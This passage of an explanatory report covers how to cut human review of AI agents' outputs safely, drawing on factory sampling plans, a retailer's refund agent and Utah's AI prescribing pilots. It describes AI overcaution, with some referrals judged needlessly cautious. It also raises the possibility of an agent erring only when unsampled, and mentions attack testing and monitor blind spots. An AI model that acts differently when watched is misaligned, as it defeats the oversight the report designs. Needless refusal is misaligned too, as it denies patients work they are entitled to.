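Before the agent deals with real customers, the retailer could run it on 1,000 old requests that clerks have already answered, with payments switched off, and compare its answers with theirs. This would expose common faults before they cost anyone money. The test could also include requests that are rare at launch, such as returns of Christmas presents in March.

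OpenAI has tried this on a much larger scale. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model and had a new model write the next reply. They used the results to predict how often the new model would misbehave after release. Across four releases and about 1.3 million conversations, the predictions were generally within two to five times the real rate. Such predictions are useful for spotting large problems but too imprecise to set a review rate. If the retailer's replay had a similar margin, the real error rate could be 2.5% when the predicted rate was 0.5%.

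One prediction was much further off. Williams and colleagues expected one type of misbehaviour in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but it occurred in 35.2, 21 times as many. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product. The retailer could easily have the same problem. If it replays last month's request about the cracked lamp, the order record may now include the $40 refund a clerk has since paid, so the agent will see a different case from the one the clerk saw.

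Tests can do more than live review to find rare and serious faults, because testers can try to cause them. Kaur imagines an attack that succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe system and 10% of the time against a safe one. One failed attack is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 ordinary clean trials would be for a fault rate of 1 in 1,000. To learn how well its attacks work, the retailer would have to try them on a copy of the agent with a fault deliberately added.

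A clean test result applies only to the kinds of request in the test, though. Kaur points out that it places no limit on the error rate in real use unless there is some reason to think that live requests are similar. The retailer also can't create more evidence by running 50 old requests 20 times each. Chatrath and colleagues count repeated runs of one case as a single case.

### The refund agent from launch to decision

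Before launch, Barratt and finance agree on what the agent must achieve for review to fall from 100% to 25%. Barratt accepts up to 10 uncorrected errors per 1,000 answers. With a 25% review rate and an 80% catch rate, 1,000 × *e* × (1 − 0.25 × 0.8) must be no more than 10, so the agent's error rate, *e*, can be at most 1.25%. At that rate, the clerks would find errors in 1% of the answers they read.

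The test will last four weeks, so that it includes the end of a month, and will cover 3,000 change-of-mind requests and 1,000 damage claims. The 95% upper bound will stay within the limit only if the clerks find no more than 20 errors in the first group and no more than 4 in the second.

In weeks 1 to 4, the clerks review 4,000 answers and find 128 errors, or 3.2%. The agent is far from ready, but about 100 of the errors come from just two faults, an outdated page of the returns policy and a date field that the agent misreads. Novak fixes both in week 5. Because the agent has changed, the test starts in week 6 with an empty record.

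| | Change of mind | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Answers reviewed, weeks 6 to 9 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Most errors allowed | 20 | 4 |
| Errors found | 11 | 13 |
| Estimated error rate, allowing for missed errors | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| 95% upper bound | 0.8% | 2.6% |
| Decision | Review 25% | Keep reviewing 100% |

The clerks still read all 250 damage claims a week and about 188 of the 750 change-of-mind answers, which takes 22 hours instead of 50. Even if both error rates are at their upper bounds, about 6 wrong answers a week will go uncorrected, which is within Barratt's limit. If Barratt had looked only at the total, 24 errors in 4,000 answers would have seemed good enough for both groups.

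The test is strict enough that a good agent can fail it. An agent that is wrong on 1% of change-of-mind requests meets the 1.25% limit but has only about a one-in-four chance of passing. On damage claims, where the sample is smaller, even an agent with a 0.5% error rate would fail more than a third of the time. The retailer can reduce the risk of a good agent failing by chance if it plans a longer test, which takes 50 hours of review a week.

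The clerks also found no privacy breaches in the 4,000 answers. By the rule of three, the agent could still be causing as many as one breach in about every 1,300 answers, or about 39 in a year of 52,000 answers. Barratt therefore leaves the software's limits and the approval rules for riskier actions unchanged.

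## Moving from full review to sampling

When the retailer cut review of change-of-mind requests from 100% to 25%, the clerks' weekly reading fell from 50 hours to 22. Barratt still has to decide how much further the rate can fall, and what the clerks should do when they find an error in the sample. Factory inspectors faced the same choices about goods off a production line, and statisticians have been designing rules for making these decisions since the 1940s.

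### Dodge's continuous sampling plan

Harold Dodge, a statistician in the Bell Telephone system, published the first such plan for continuous production in 1943. Statisticians call it CSP-1. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958), from Bell Labs, describes how it works:

1. The inspector checks every item until *i* items in a row are good.
2. The inspector then checks only a fraction *f* of the items.
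3. On finding a bad item, the inspector returns to checking everything, and starts counting to *i* again.

The inspector can pick the sample by chance or take every *n*th item, according to Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, a review of the field. If *p* is the error rate, then in the long run

average share inspected = *f* ÷ (*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*)^*i*)

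Suppose the retailer used this plan with *i* = 100 and *f* = 10%, and the agent was wrong 1% of the time. On average, each spell of full review would last 173 answers, and each spell of sampling would last 1,000, of which the clerks would read 100. They would read 273 of every 1,173 answers, or about 23%. If they caught and corrected every error they saw, 0.77% of all answers would still go out wrong.

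If the agent were wrong 5% of the time, the clerks would rarely see 100 good answers in a row. Full review would last about 3,360 answers on average, and sampling would last 200. The clerks would read about 95% of the answers, and 0.25% of all answers would go out wrong.

So the worse agent lets fewer errors through, because its mistakes keep it under full review. Girshick (1948), in *Sampling Inspection Plans for Continuous Production*, describes the same effect in batch inspection, where inspectors check every item in a batch that fails. He points out that the improvement takes a lot of inspection. At 1,000 answers a week, the clerks would spend 47 hours reviewing the worse agent's answers and 12 reviewing the better one's.

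The most errors get through when the agent is wrong about 2.1% of the time. Its mistakes are then common enough to matter but too rare to keep it under full review, and 1.09% of the answers sent out are wrong. Statisticians call this maximum the "average outgoing quality limit". A factory can promise its customers that limit without knowing its production line's defect rate.

### What happens when reviewers miss errors

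Dodge's limit holds only if inspectors catch every error in the answers they read. If the clerks catch only 80%, the rest stay in the answers, and the clerks return to full review less often because they find fewer errors. The table uses the same plan as before.

| Agent's error rate | Share read, perfect reviewers | Errors left per 1,000 | Share read, 80% catch rate | Errors left per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
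| 0.1% | 11% | 0.9 | 11% | 0.9 |
| 1% | 23% | 7.7 | 20% | 8.4 |
| 2% | 46% | 10.9 | 36% | 14.3 |
| 5% | 95% | 2.5 | 87% | 15.3 |
| 10% | Almost 100% | Almost none | Almost 100% | 20.2 |

With imperfect reviewers, the 5% agent leaves six times as many uncaught errors as it does with perfect ones. The number of uncaught errors also no longer has an upper limit, because reviewers miss a fifth of all errors even under permanent full review.

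A plan that adjusts review according to the errors people find will therefore reduce review when reviewers get worse, which is when the retailer needs more of it. When Chatrath and colleagues lowered the assumed success rate of human review from 90% to 80%, the average share of cases that needed a person rose by 23 percentage points, to 76%. In 311 of the 496 arrangements they tested, the only way to meet the target was to send every case to a person. The retailer should check its clerks' catch rate before every reduction in review.

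Dodge also assumed that the error rate stays constant. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still guarantees a limit without that assumption, but in the refund example the limit rises from 1.09% to 8.2%. Errors would reach that limit only if the agent were right whenever the clerks read everything and wrong whenever they sampled. Hryniewicz reports that critics find this unrealistic, since it would take an "evil demon" who knows what the inspector is doing. As a precaution, the retailer can keep the current review rate out of anything the agent can read.

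### Plans that tolerate an occasional error

Returning to full review after a single error is impractical for an agent that is usually right. Suppose the agent is wrong on 0.5% of change-of-mind requests and the clerks read 188 of them a week. They would find an error, and have to return to reading everything, in about half the weeks. Hryniewicz calls this rule the plan's weakest point because such frequent changes are hard to organise.

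Dodge and a colleague, Mary Torrey, relaxed this rule in 1951. Under their CSP-2 plan, inspectors keep sampling after one bad item and return to full inspection only if they find another among the next *k* items they sample. With *k* = 100, the clerks would return to full review after about one in three of the errors they found. CSP-2 tolerates isolated mistakes but gives less protection when quality suddenly drops. Under their next plan, CSP-3, inspectors therefore also check the four items immediately after a bad one.

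The US Census Bureau used a different plan to control clerical errors in coding answers and punching cards. As Girshick describes it, inspectors check one item from each group of *k* until they have found *m* errors. If that took at least *N* checks, they start counting again. If it took fewer, they first inspect a stretch of new work in full, which is longer when the errors came faster.

For example, the clerks could read one answer in ten and, at the fifth error, count how many they had read. If they had read at least 450, they would carry on sampling. If they had read only 250, they would read all of the next 2,000 answers. With perfect reviewers, this keeps the long-run average share of wrong answers at or below 1%, even if the agent's error rate changes. But Girshick warns of a closely related plan that errors can bunch together and make the quality so uneven that the guarantee loses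 much of its value.

### Skip-lot sampling and ISO 2859

In much factory inspection, inspectors check a sample from each batch, or "lot", and accept or reject the whole lot on the result. In 1955 Dodge introduced skip-lot sampling. *Skip-Lot Sampling* (1990) explains that this method lets inspectors skip some lots entirely once earlier ones have passed.

The main international standard for this kind of inspection is ISO 2859-1, which covers records and administrative procedures as well as manufactured goods. Its third edition, published in January 2026, added skip-lot sampling (Vandenbemden, *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1*, 2026). Under the final draft, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2025), inspectors may start skipping lots when the previous ten have met the criteria. They then inspect two lots in five, chosen at random. US agricultural rules allow inspectors to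 check half or a quarter of lots. *Flow diagram for skip lot sampling and inspection*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the choice to be strictly random, so inspectors can't take every other lot.

Skip-lot sampling makes sense when each inspection takes a lot of setup, such as a trip to a warehouse. It suits the refund agent less well. If the clerks treated each day's answers as one lot and skipped three days in five, they would have a 60% chance of missing a database failure that lasted one day. Reading a few answers every day would take no longer and would probably reveal the failure.

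The standard's switching rules are more useful to the retailer. They set three levels of inspection: normal, tightened (which makes a lot harder to pass) and reduced. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* and a help page from the testing-equipment maker Instron, *Acceptance Sampling*, summarise them:

| Change | Condition |
|---|---|
| Normal to reduced | A "switching score" of at least 30, steady production, and approval from the responsible authority |
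| Reduced to normal | One lot fails |
| Normal to tightened | Two lots fail out of five or fewer in a row |
| Tightened to normal | Five lots in a row pass |
| Tightened to no acceptance by sampling | Five lots fail during tightened inspection |

In the simplest sampling plans, each lot that passes adds two points to a score, and a failed lot resets it to zero. Reduced inspection requires 30 points, or 15 passing lots in a row, and a single failed lot ends reduced inspection. If each lot were one working day's answers, the agent would need three weeks without a failed lot.

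Someone has to approve a reduction, while an increase follows automatically from the results. Similarly, the retailer's finance team must agree to less review, but Barratt can order more without its approval. The last row is also worth copying, because an agent that keeps failing should be repaired rather than checked forever. The US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1916* likewise allows a return from tightened to normal inspection only after the producer has corrected the cause of the faults.

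One part of the standard's reasoning doesn't apply to AI agents. ISO says the rules put "economic and psychological pressure" on producers to maintain quality. A refund agent won't work harder to avoid inspection, but its supplier might if the contract makes the supplier pay for the extra review.

### When full review pays for itself

None of these plans takes account of what an error costs. Full review is worth its cost as long as

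error rate × catch rate × loss avoided per error caught > cost of one review

A three-minute review at $25 an hour costs $1.25. Catching an error saves what it would have cost if uncaught, minus the cost of correcting it. Suppose that saving is $40 for change-of-mind requests and $120 for damage claims, where a wrong refusal may also lose the retailer a customer.

| | Damage claims | Change of mind |
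|---|---|---|
| Estimated error rate | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| Catch rate | 80% | 80% |
| Loss avoided per error caught | $120 | $40 |
| Value of one review | $1.54 | $0.16 |
| Cost of one review | $1.25 | $1.25 |
| Does full review pay? | Yes | No |

Reading all 750 change-of-mind answers would cost about $940 a week and prevent about $120 of losses. Reading all 250 damage claims costs about $310 and prevents about $380. Reading every answer costs as much as it saves when the error rate is 3.9% for change-of-mind requests and 1.3% for damage claims. Hryniewicz calls this rate the "break-even quality".

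The result for damage claims would reverse if the average loss were below about $98. Hryniewicz suggests working with a range of costs when nobody knows the exact figure. If Barratt thinks an error on a damage claim costs between $80 and $200, the break-even error rate is between 0.8% and 2.0%. The agent's 1.6% falls inside that range, so Barratt can't use the rule to choose between full review and sampling, and has good reason to keep reading everything for now.

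Taken literally, the rule never leads to sampling. If the error rate is constant and costs rise in proportion to the number of items, the cheapest policy is to inspect everything or nothing, depending on which side of the break-even point the error rate falls. Hryniewicz traces this result through several decades of research and notes that sampling can be cheapest only when quality varies around the break-even point.

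An agent's error rate can change, though, and the retailer won't know unless somebody reads some answers. Reading 5% of change-of-mind answers costs about $47 a week, or $2,400 a year. If a change to the website caused the agent to get one in ten of these answers wrong, the errors would cost $3,000 a week at $40 each. If this happened once a year, finding the problem through sampling just one week before complaints revealed it would save more than the year's sampling costs.

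### How long a new fault goes unnoticed

The lower the review rate, the more bad answers a new fault produces before anyone reads one of them. If the clerks choose answers at random at a review rate *r*, the average number of bad answers up to and including the first one they read is 1 ÷ *r*, or 20 at a 5% review rate. The number can be much higher, though. The chance that the clerks have read none of the first *n* bad answers is (1 − *r*)^*n*, which at a 5% review rate falls below 5% only when *n* reaches 59.

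A clerk who reads a bad answer may also fail to recognise it. The last two columns below allow for an 80% catch rate.

| Review rate | Bad answers until a clerk reads one, on average | Until this is 95% likely | Bad answers until a clerk recognises one, on average | Until this is 95% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 6 |
| 25% | 4 | 11 | 5 | 14 |
| 10% | 10 | 29 | 12.5 | 36 |
| 5% | 20 | 59 | 25 | 74 |
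| 1% | 100 | 299 | 125 | 373 |

The number of weeks this takes depends on how often the fault occurs. If it spoils 2% of the 750 change-of-mind answers, the agent produces 15 bad ones a week, and at a 5% review rate the clerks will take nearly two weeks on average to recognise one. If they save up the sample to read every Friday, it will take several days longer. One wrong answer may look like an isolated mistake, so it may take two or three before anyone suspects a new fault.

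Dodge used this kind of calculation to choose *f*. He specified how bad the process might become, how many items could pass before the inspector noticed, and what risk of missing the change was acceptable. Barratt can do the same. Suppose the goal is a 95% chance that, within a week, a clerk will recognise at least one error from a fault that spoils a tenth of the answers. At an 80% catch rate, clerks would need to read 5% of the 750 change-of-mind answers, or about 38 a week, and 15% of the 250 damage-claim answers, which is also about 38. The less common type of request needs the higher rate because the chance of noticing a fault depends more on the number of answers read than on the percentage.

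These figures are reasonable minimum rates for the refund agent, however good its record becomes. In quiet weeks, the clerks should still read 38 answers of each type, because 5% of 300 answers would be only 15.

Some organisations review far less. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) estimates from Anthropic's published figures that the company's staff read about 0.0001% of its AI agents' activity or less. At 0.0001%, the retailer's clerks would read one refund answer every 19 years. Anthropic's AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week as suspicious, and people read about 50 of those. Reading flagged transcripts is a sensible way to look for serious problems, but it doesn't reveal the error rate in everything else, and people may never see a fault that the monitors don't recognise.

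### A stepped schedule for the refund agent

The schedule below starts from the test the agent has already taken. If the catch rate is 80%, the error limits keep the 95% upper bound on the agent's error rate low enough to meet Barratt's limit of 10 uncorrected errors per 1,000 answers.

| Type of request | New review rate | Answers read a week | Condition for moving to this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
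| Change of mind | 25% | 188 | No more than 20 errors in 3,000 answers at full review (passed, with 11) |
| Change of mind | 10% | 75 | No more than 6 errors in 1,500 answers at 25%, which takes 8 weeks |
| Change of mind | 5% (minimum) | 38 | No more than 9 errors in 1,950 answers at 10%, which takes 26 weeks |
| Damage | 25% | 63 | No more than 4 errors in 1,000 answers at full review, which takes 4 weeks |
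| Damage | 15% (minimum) | 38 | No more than 3 errors in 1,000 answers at 25%, which takes 16 weeks |

Every step has four other conditions:

- The count includes only randomly chosen answers from the current step, so an excellent first month can't hide a poor third one.
- The model, the agent's instructions and the returns policy have stayed the same throughout.
- Nobody has found a serious or critical error whose cause Novak has yet to fix.
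- Finance has checked the clerks' catch rate and agrees to the reduction.

If the catch rate is below 80%, the limits must be stricter, because the clerks are finding a smaller share of the errors. At 60%, for instance, the agent could move to the 10% rate only if the clerks found no more than 4 errors in 1,500 answers, instead of 6.

The retailer also has to plant fewer errors as the clerks read less. Twenty a week is reasonable among the 438 answers they read now. But if they read only 75 genuine answers, 20 planted errors would make up more than a fifth of what they read and would probably inflate the measured catch rate. Planting three or four would keep the share closer to what it is now, but collecting 100 results would then take about six months.

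The later steps also take longer because evidence about the agent arrives more slowly. The clerks can read 1,500 change-of-mind answers in 2 weeks at full review, but they need 8 weeks at 25%, 20 weeks at 10% and 40 weeks at 5%. Even a good agent may take longer than this, because one that is wrong 0.5% of the time has about a 60% chance of passing the eight-week test. If it fails, it stays at 25% for another eight weeks and is tested again.

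If the agent passes everything, the clerks will read about 75 answers a week, which takes less than four hours. The approval rules for large refunds and other risky actions stay the same at every step.

### Gradual steps or one switch

Dodge's original plan has only two settings, full inspection and a fixed sample. In 1955 Lieberman and Herbert Solomon proposed a plan with several levels, in which inspectors sample less and less as good results accumulate and go back one level when they find a bad item. Hryniewicz explains that this avoids a drawback of Dodge's plan, in which the sampling rate stays the same however good the product is.

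The retailer could instead move change-of-mind requests straight from full review to the 5% minimum. Judged only by its error rate, the agent already qualifies. A test for this move would have allowed up to 16 errors in 3,000 answers, and the clerks found 11. Reviewing 25% for 8 weeks and then 10% for 26 weeks costs about $2,700 more than dropping to 5% immediately. If the agent stays as good as it is now, the extra review will catch about nine more errors, worth roughly $350.

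The other $2,350 is in effect insurance against the agent getting worse. Four weeks of full review can't show how it will handle the Christmas rush or a new range of products, and a fault that appears during those months will cause less damage if the clerks are reading 25% of answers rather than 5%. Whether the insurance is worth buying depends mainly on what an error costs. A single switch would be defensible for change-of-mind refunds of about $40. The case for reducing review in steps is stronger for damage claims, where errors cost three times as much and the agent hasn't yet passed the first test.

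Reducing review in steps also makes it easier to return to full review. The number of outputs needing review, multiplied by the time each takes, must fit within the reviewers' available time, which *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) writes as *V* × *L* ≤ *C*. If the retailer drops to the minimum rates and immediately gives the clerks other work, a bad week could require 50 hours of review when only 20 are available. The clerks would have to leave 60% of the answers unread or spend just over a minute on each. *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence that patent examiners who get less time per application search less and grant more patents, and that those patents are less likely to be valid.

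A retailer that prefers one switch therefore needs a plan for finding reviewers at short notice. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends deciding in advance how much work each reviewer can handle. When the work exceeds that, the organisation should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or bring in more reviewers. The retailer could hold refunds for an extra day or borrow people from the telephone team.

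A plan can also combine the two approaches. In 1972 Harold Sackrowitz proposed one in which the result of full inspection determines how far the sampling rate falls. If the first *i* items are all good, inspectors go directly to a lower rate, but if they need several attempts to reach *i* good items in a row, they begin at a higher one. Before the first test, Barratt could have written a similar rule that would reduce review to 25% if there were 20 or fewer errors in 3,000 answers, and to 10% if there were 12 or fewer.

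## Utah's AI prescribing pilots: a published review schedule

Utah has published a schedule for reviewing AI agents' prescriptions. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive certain rules so that companies can try out AI systems under supervision. It has used this power to let three companies' systems prescribe drugs, which the law otherwise reserves for licensed professionals. In each pilot, physicians first approve every prescription before it goes out, then review prescriptions afterwards, and finally check only a sample.

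The first company, Doctronic, started in January 2026. Its AI renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, asthma and depression. Legion Health's AI renews prescriptions only for psychiatric drugs. Nolla Health's AI, which started on 5 October 2026, issues new prescriptions, but only for acne treatments applied to the skin.

A Doctronic renewal begins with an identity check and a photograph of the pill bottle or its label. The AI looks the patient up in Surescripts, a national record of prescriptions that pharmacies have filled, and asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and changes in health. It then renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists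 see that the renewal came from an AI. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets these rules. The parties signed it in October 2025, although it is titled a draft.

### What the schedules count

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
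| Retrospective review | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Up to about the 500th or 600th patient |
| Sampling after that | 5–10% of renewals, monthly | Random sample, monthly | Weekly sample |
| Agreement with physicians needed to move on | No figure set | Over 98%, then over 99% | No figure reported |

Under the signed agreement, the first phase of Doctronic's pilot covers the first 250 patients, whatever drugs they take, which averages little more than one patient per drug. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation’s First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026), a law firm's summary, instead describes a review of the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. Doctronic's drug list has nine classes, so that would require at least 2,250 reviews.

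Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle says many patients return for a second or third prescription, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. If 250 patients renewed two drugs each, physicians would review 500 decisions, but each patient's two decisions would be related. For example, an AI that missed a patient's kidney disease could wrongly renew both a diabetes drug and a blood-pressure drug. Counting patients is therefore more cautious than counting decisions.

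Fierce Healthcare also reports that Doctronic will sample 10% of cases in phase two. Under the agreement, physicians review every decision for the next 1,000 patients in that phase, and sampling starts only in phase three. The 10% figure may reflect a later change, since the Office can change the plan in writing, or it may be a mistake. If each of the 1,000 patients renewed one drug and the AI got 1% of renewals wrong, physicians would review about ten wrong renewals under the agreement and about one with 10% sampling.

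Sources differ on where Nolla's second stage ends. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) puts it at the 500th patient. But Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, said doctors would review prescriptions afterwards for roughly the next 500 patients, which would bring the total to about 600 (KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*). The difference changes the strength of the evidence only slightly.

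### Why 99.2% and 91% are hard to compare

Doctronic supported its application to the state with a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, in which its AI chose the same treatment plan as the clinician 99.2% of the time. The study convinced the founders that their system could renew prescriptions safely, and it impressed Utah's Department of Commerce, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). In the first five months of live use, physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew, according to the state's data sheet, cited in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

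The study covered urgent care rather than renewals, so the AI didn't necessarily do worse in live use. Urgent-care patients usually arrive with a new problem, and the AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of cases. In at least 18% of cases, therefore, the treatment plans matched although the diagnoses didn't. For example, two clinicians who disagree about the cause of a cough may both recommend rest and fluids.

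Renewing a prescription means deciding whether the patient should keep taking the drug. A physician can reasonably want a blood test before deciding, and the live figures count that as a disagreement. TechTarget reports that in the other 9% of cases the reviewer wanted more information, such as laboratory results, which doesn't mean the reviewer found the renewal to be wrong.

The 91% also excludes the 28% of cases that the AI referred to a physician instead of recommending renewal. Reviewers thought the referral was right in 69% of those cases and overcautious in the rest. Across all cases, physicians agreed with the AI about 85% of the time (0.72 × 0.91 + 0.28 × 0.69).

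Fierce Healthcare gives a third figure, reporting that at least one physician reviewer found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. A second physician looked at a case only when the first wanted more information, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. If second physicians had also read the approved renewals and questioned 5% of them, both reviewers would have approved only about 86% of the total.

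*Healthcare AI*, a set of slides from the State of Utah for its medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. The comparison is useful because no AI could agree with every physician when physicians disagree among themselves. But agreement doesn't show that the renewals are safe, since the AI and the reviewer can make the same mistake.

They are especially likely to do so when both lack the same information. The physicians judged each renewal on what the AI had collected. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has picked up, but not recent test results or a diagnosis the patient forgot to mention. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) concedes that this gap matters most in treating long-term illness, which is what Doctronic's AI does.

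The Office still decided against making health records compulsory. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book a free telehealth appointment, and ask those who decline for a reason. It argued that a strict rule would exclude many people without a regular doctor, who make up 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. It also noted that pharmacists and telehealth doctors already renew prescriptions without full records. These points are a reasonable defence of the pilot's safety relative to ordinary practice, but they don't show how many bad renewals both the AI and the reviewer approve.

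### Whether the thresholds are high enough

Even if the first phase produced no errors, it would be only modest evidence. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the error rate would be 3% for Nolla and 1.2% for Doctronic. Nolla's would fall to 0.6% after 500 patients without an error. If Doctronic's AI recommends renewal for 72% of its 250 patients, only about 180 of them test its recommendations to renew, and the upper bound for those recommendations would be 1.7%.

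The evidence about any one type of drug is even weaker. Suppose 12 of the 250 patients take blood thinners and the AI handles all 12 correctly. Its error rate on blood thinners could still be as high as 22%. If Doctronic made no errors across the 1,250 patients in its first two phases, the upper bound on its overall error rate would fall to about 0.24%. At that rate, an AI that renewed 10,000 prescriptions a month could still get 24 of them wrong.

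If Doctronic's live rates continued, the first physician would question 90 of every 1,000 renewals the AI recommended, and in 30 cases neither physician would find the renewal appropriate. In phase one, a physician can deal with these before the patient gets the drug, but in phase two the patient may already be taking it.

How much this matters depends on what was wrong with the 30. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to its public status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic analysed the disagreements using a published risk scale, and none of the reported cases ranked above "minor-to-moderate risk". This is reassuring, but a few months with few patients would probably reveal only fairly common kinds of harm.

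The agreement requires Doctronic to measure how often physicians agree with the AI, how often the AI approves requests and how often prescriptions reach the pharmacy. It sets no target for any of these, so it doesn't determine whether 91% is good enough for phase two. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials promised that the AI must show consistent safety before phase two begins and said the state could modify or cancel the pilot "if safety benchmarks are not met". Since the benchmarks have no numbers, outsiders can't check whether Doctronic has met them.

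Legion's pilot has clearer rules. Physicians must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to a Utah Department of Commerce briefing. This allows at most 4 disagreements in the first stage and 9 in the second. Doctronic's AI, with its 91% agreement rate, would average 22 or 23 disagreements in 250 renewals, assuming Legion's reviewers count disagreements in the same way. An AI with a 97% agreement rate would have a 13% chance of passing the first stage but would almost certainly fail the second.

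Neither Doctronic's agreement nor the briefing on Legion sets an error rate that would automatically return the AI to full review. Dodge's factory plans, by contrast, return to full review after a bad item. The Office has broad powers over Doctronic's waiver, but they depend on officials deciding to act. If Doctronic fails to meet its obligations, the Office can ask for more reports and a plan to fix the problem, and the waiver ends if the plan isn't adequate. The Office can also end the waiver at any time for any reason.

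Fierce Healthcare reported that Doctronic was still in phase one about seven months after its launch. In July, the company expected to move soon to fully automated refills (ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026)). Its 12-month agreement began in October 2025 and could be extended once, by up to 12 months. Without an extension, Doctronic had little time left for the other two phases. In October, Nolla began its first stage, in which physicians approve prescriptions for 100 patients.

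The Office has started an independent evaluation to check the figures that Doctronic reports, but the state's slides give no findings from it. Separately, outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities. The Office concluded that the pilot's safeguards make harm to typical users much less likely and prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances.

### Who reviews, who signs and who pays

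The physicians who review Doctronic's AI work for Doctronic. They know the system well, but their employer benefits when review shrinks. The retailer avoids this kind of conflict by giving finance a say. Adam Oskowitz, the physician who co-founded Doctronic with Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals because reviewers had found some of its caution excessive. The state seems less eager to reduce that caution. In its data sheet, quoted by TechTarget, it calls overcaution in a new system "appropriate and welcome".

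Doctronic's agreement also provides for a named prescriber, whom the company employs or hires on contract. Utah's licensing division has agreed not to discipline that person simply because their name is on the AI's renewals, provided they don't deal directly with the patient. This offers some protection against Elish's "moral crumple zone", since the named prescriber won't lose a licence over the AI's decision. But in the later phases, a patient could receive a prescription in the name of someone who has never seen the request.

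The waiver covers enforcement by the licensing division and doesn't stop patients from suing. In its May memorandum, the Office objected to a clause in Doctronic's terms of service stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and to a cap on damages of $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. The Office proposed deleting the clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. The state's slides list updated terms "to clarify liability" among the improvements to the pilot but don't include the new wording.

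Utah dealt with this problem earlier in Nolla's case. The *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bans Nolla from using its terms of service to limit its liability for harm from the AI's outputs. Nolla also had to submit its terms to the Office before launch.

Doctronic's agreement requires the company to have enough financial resources to run the system responsibly, but doesn't require malpractice insurance for the AI, the company or the named prescriber. An injured patient can sue, but can't tell from the agreement whether an insurer would pay. Doctronic must also protect the state from any claims arising from the pilot.

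### What the critics want

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the Doctronic pilot only after it had started. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed a letter dated 20 April 2026 asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They argued that renewing a prescription means reassessing the patient, because the dose may need changing or the patient may have developed side effects. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, likewise argued that the state shouldn't treat renewals as low-risk paperwork.

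The state refused the next day, saying that medical professionals had vetted the pilot before launch and that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. Doctronic said it was following the process as designed, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*. The state's reply is a good answer to the demand for immediate suspension, but the board worried mainly about what happens when physicians stop approving renewals in advance. The Office has since set up a joint working group with the board, and it included board members in developing Nolla's pilot.

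Some objections from members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards concerned flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms, and several blood thinners. The Office's May memorandum proposed removing flecainide from the list. For three blood thinners, it proposed questions about bleeding before every renewal and a physician visit after about 90 days. The state's slides report that one drug has been removed from Doctronic's list but don't name it. Setting stricter rules for riskier drugs makes more sense than moving all 190 to the next phase together.

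The American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, argues that agreement rates alone can't show that the AI is safe to work independently. It opposes autonomous renewals until there is independent, peer-reviewed evidence on whether the system misses clinically important problems. It also warns about automation bias, which could raise the agreement rate in phase two even if the AI hadn't improved.

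The main argument for continuing the pilot is that patients are also harmed when they run out of medicine. The Office cites an estimate that links about 125,000 US deaths a year to people not taking drugs as prescribed, and Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulties in getting prescriptions. If the AI prevented even a small part of this harm, the benefit might outweigh the damage from its mistakes. But after three months the Office acknowledged that it didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most of the measurements of benefits for later phases. Keeping the pilot in phase one limits the risk to patients but also delays the evidence needed to decide whether the risk is worth taking.

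Michelle Mello, a legal scholar at Stanford, wrote in *JAMA Health Forum* that the contract leaves Doctronic's responsibility for injuries unclear, TechTarget reports. She also warned that once people have accepted an AI system, its maker may be able to change it substantially without the same scrutiny. Doctronic hopes to add drugs to its list if the pilot goes well, but its record on the first 190 drugs wouldn't cover them. The state's slides now list Mello as a member of its healthcare AI advisory group.

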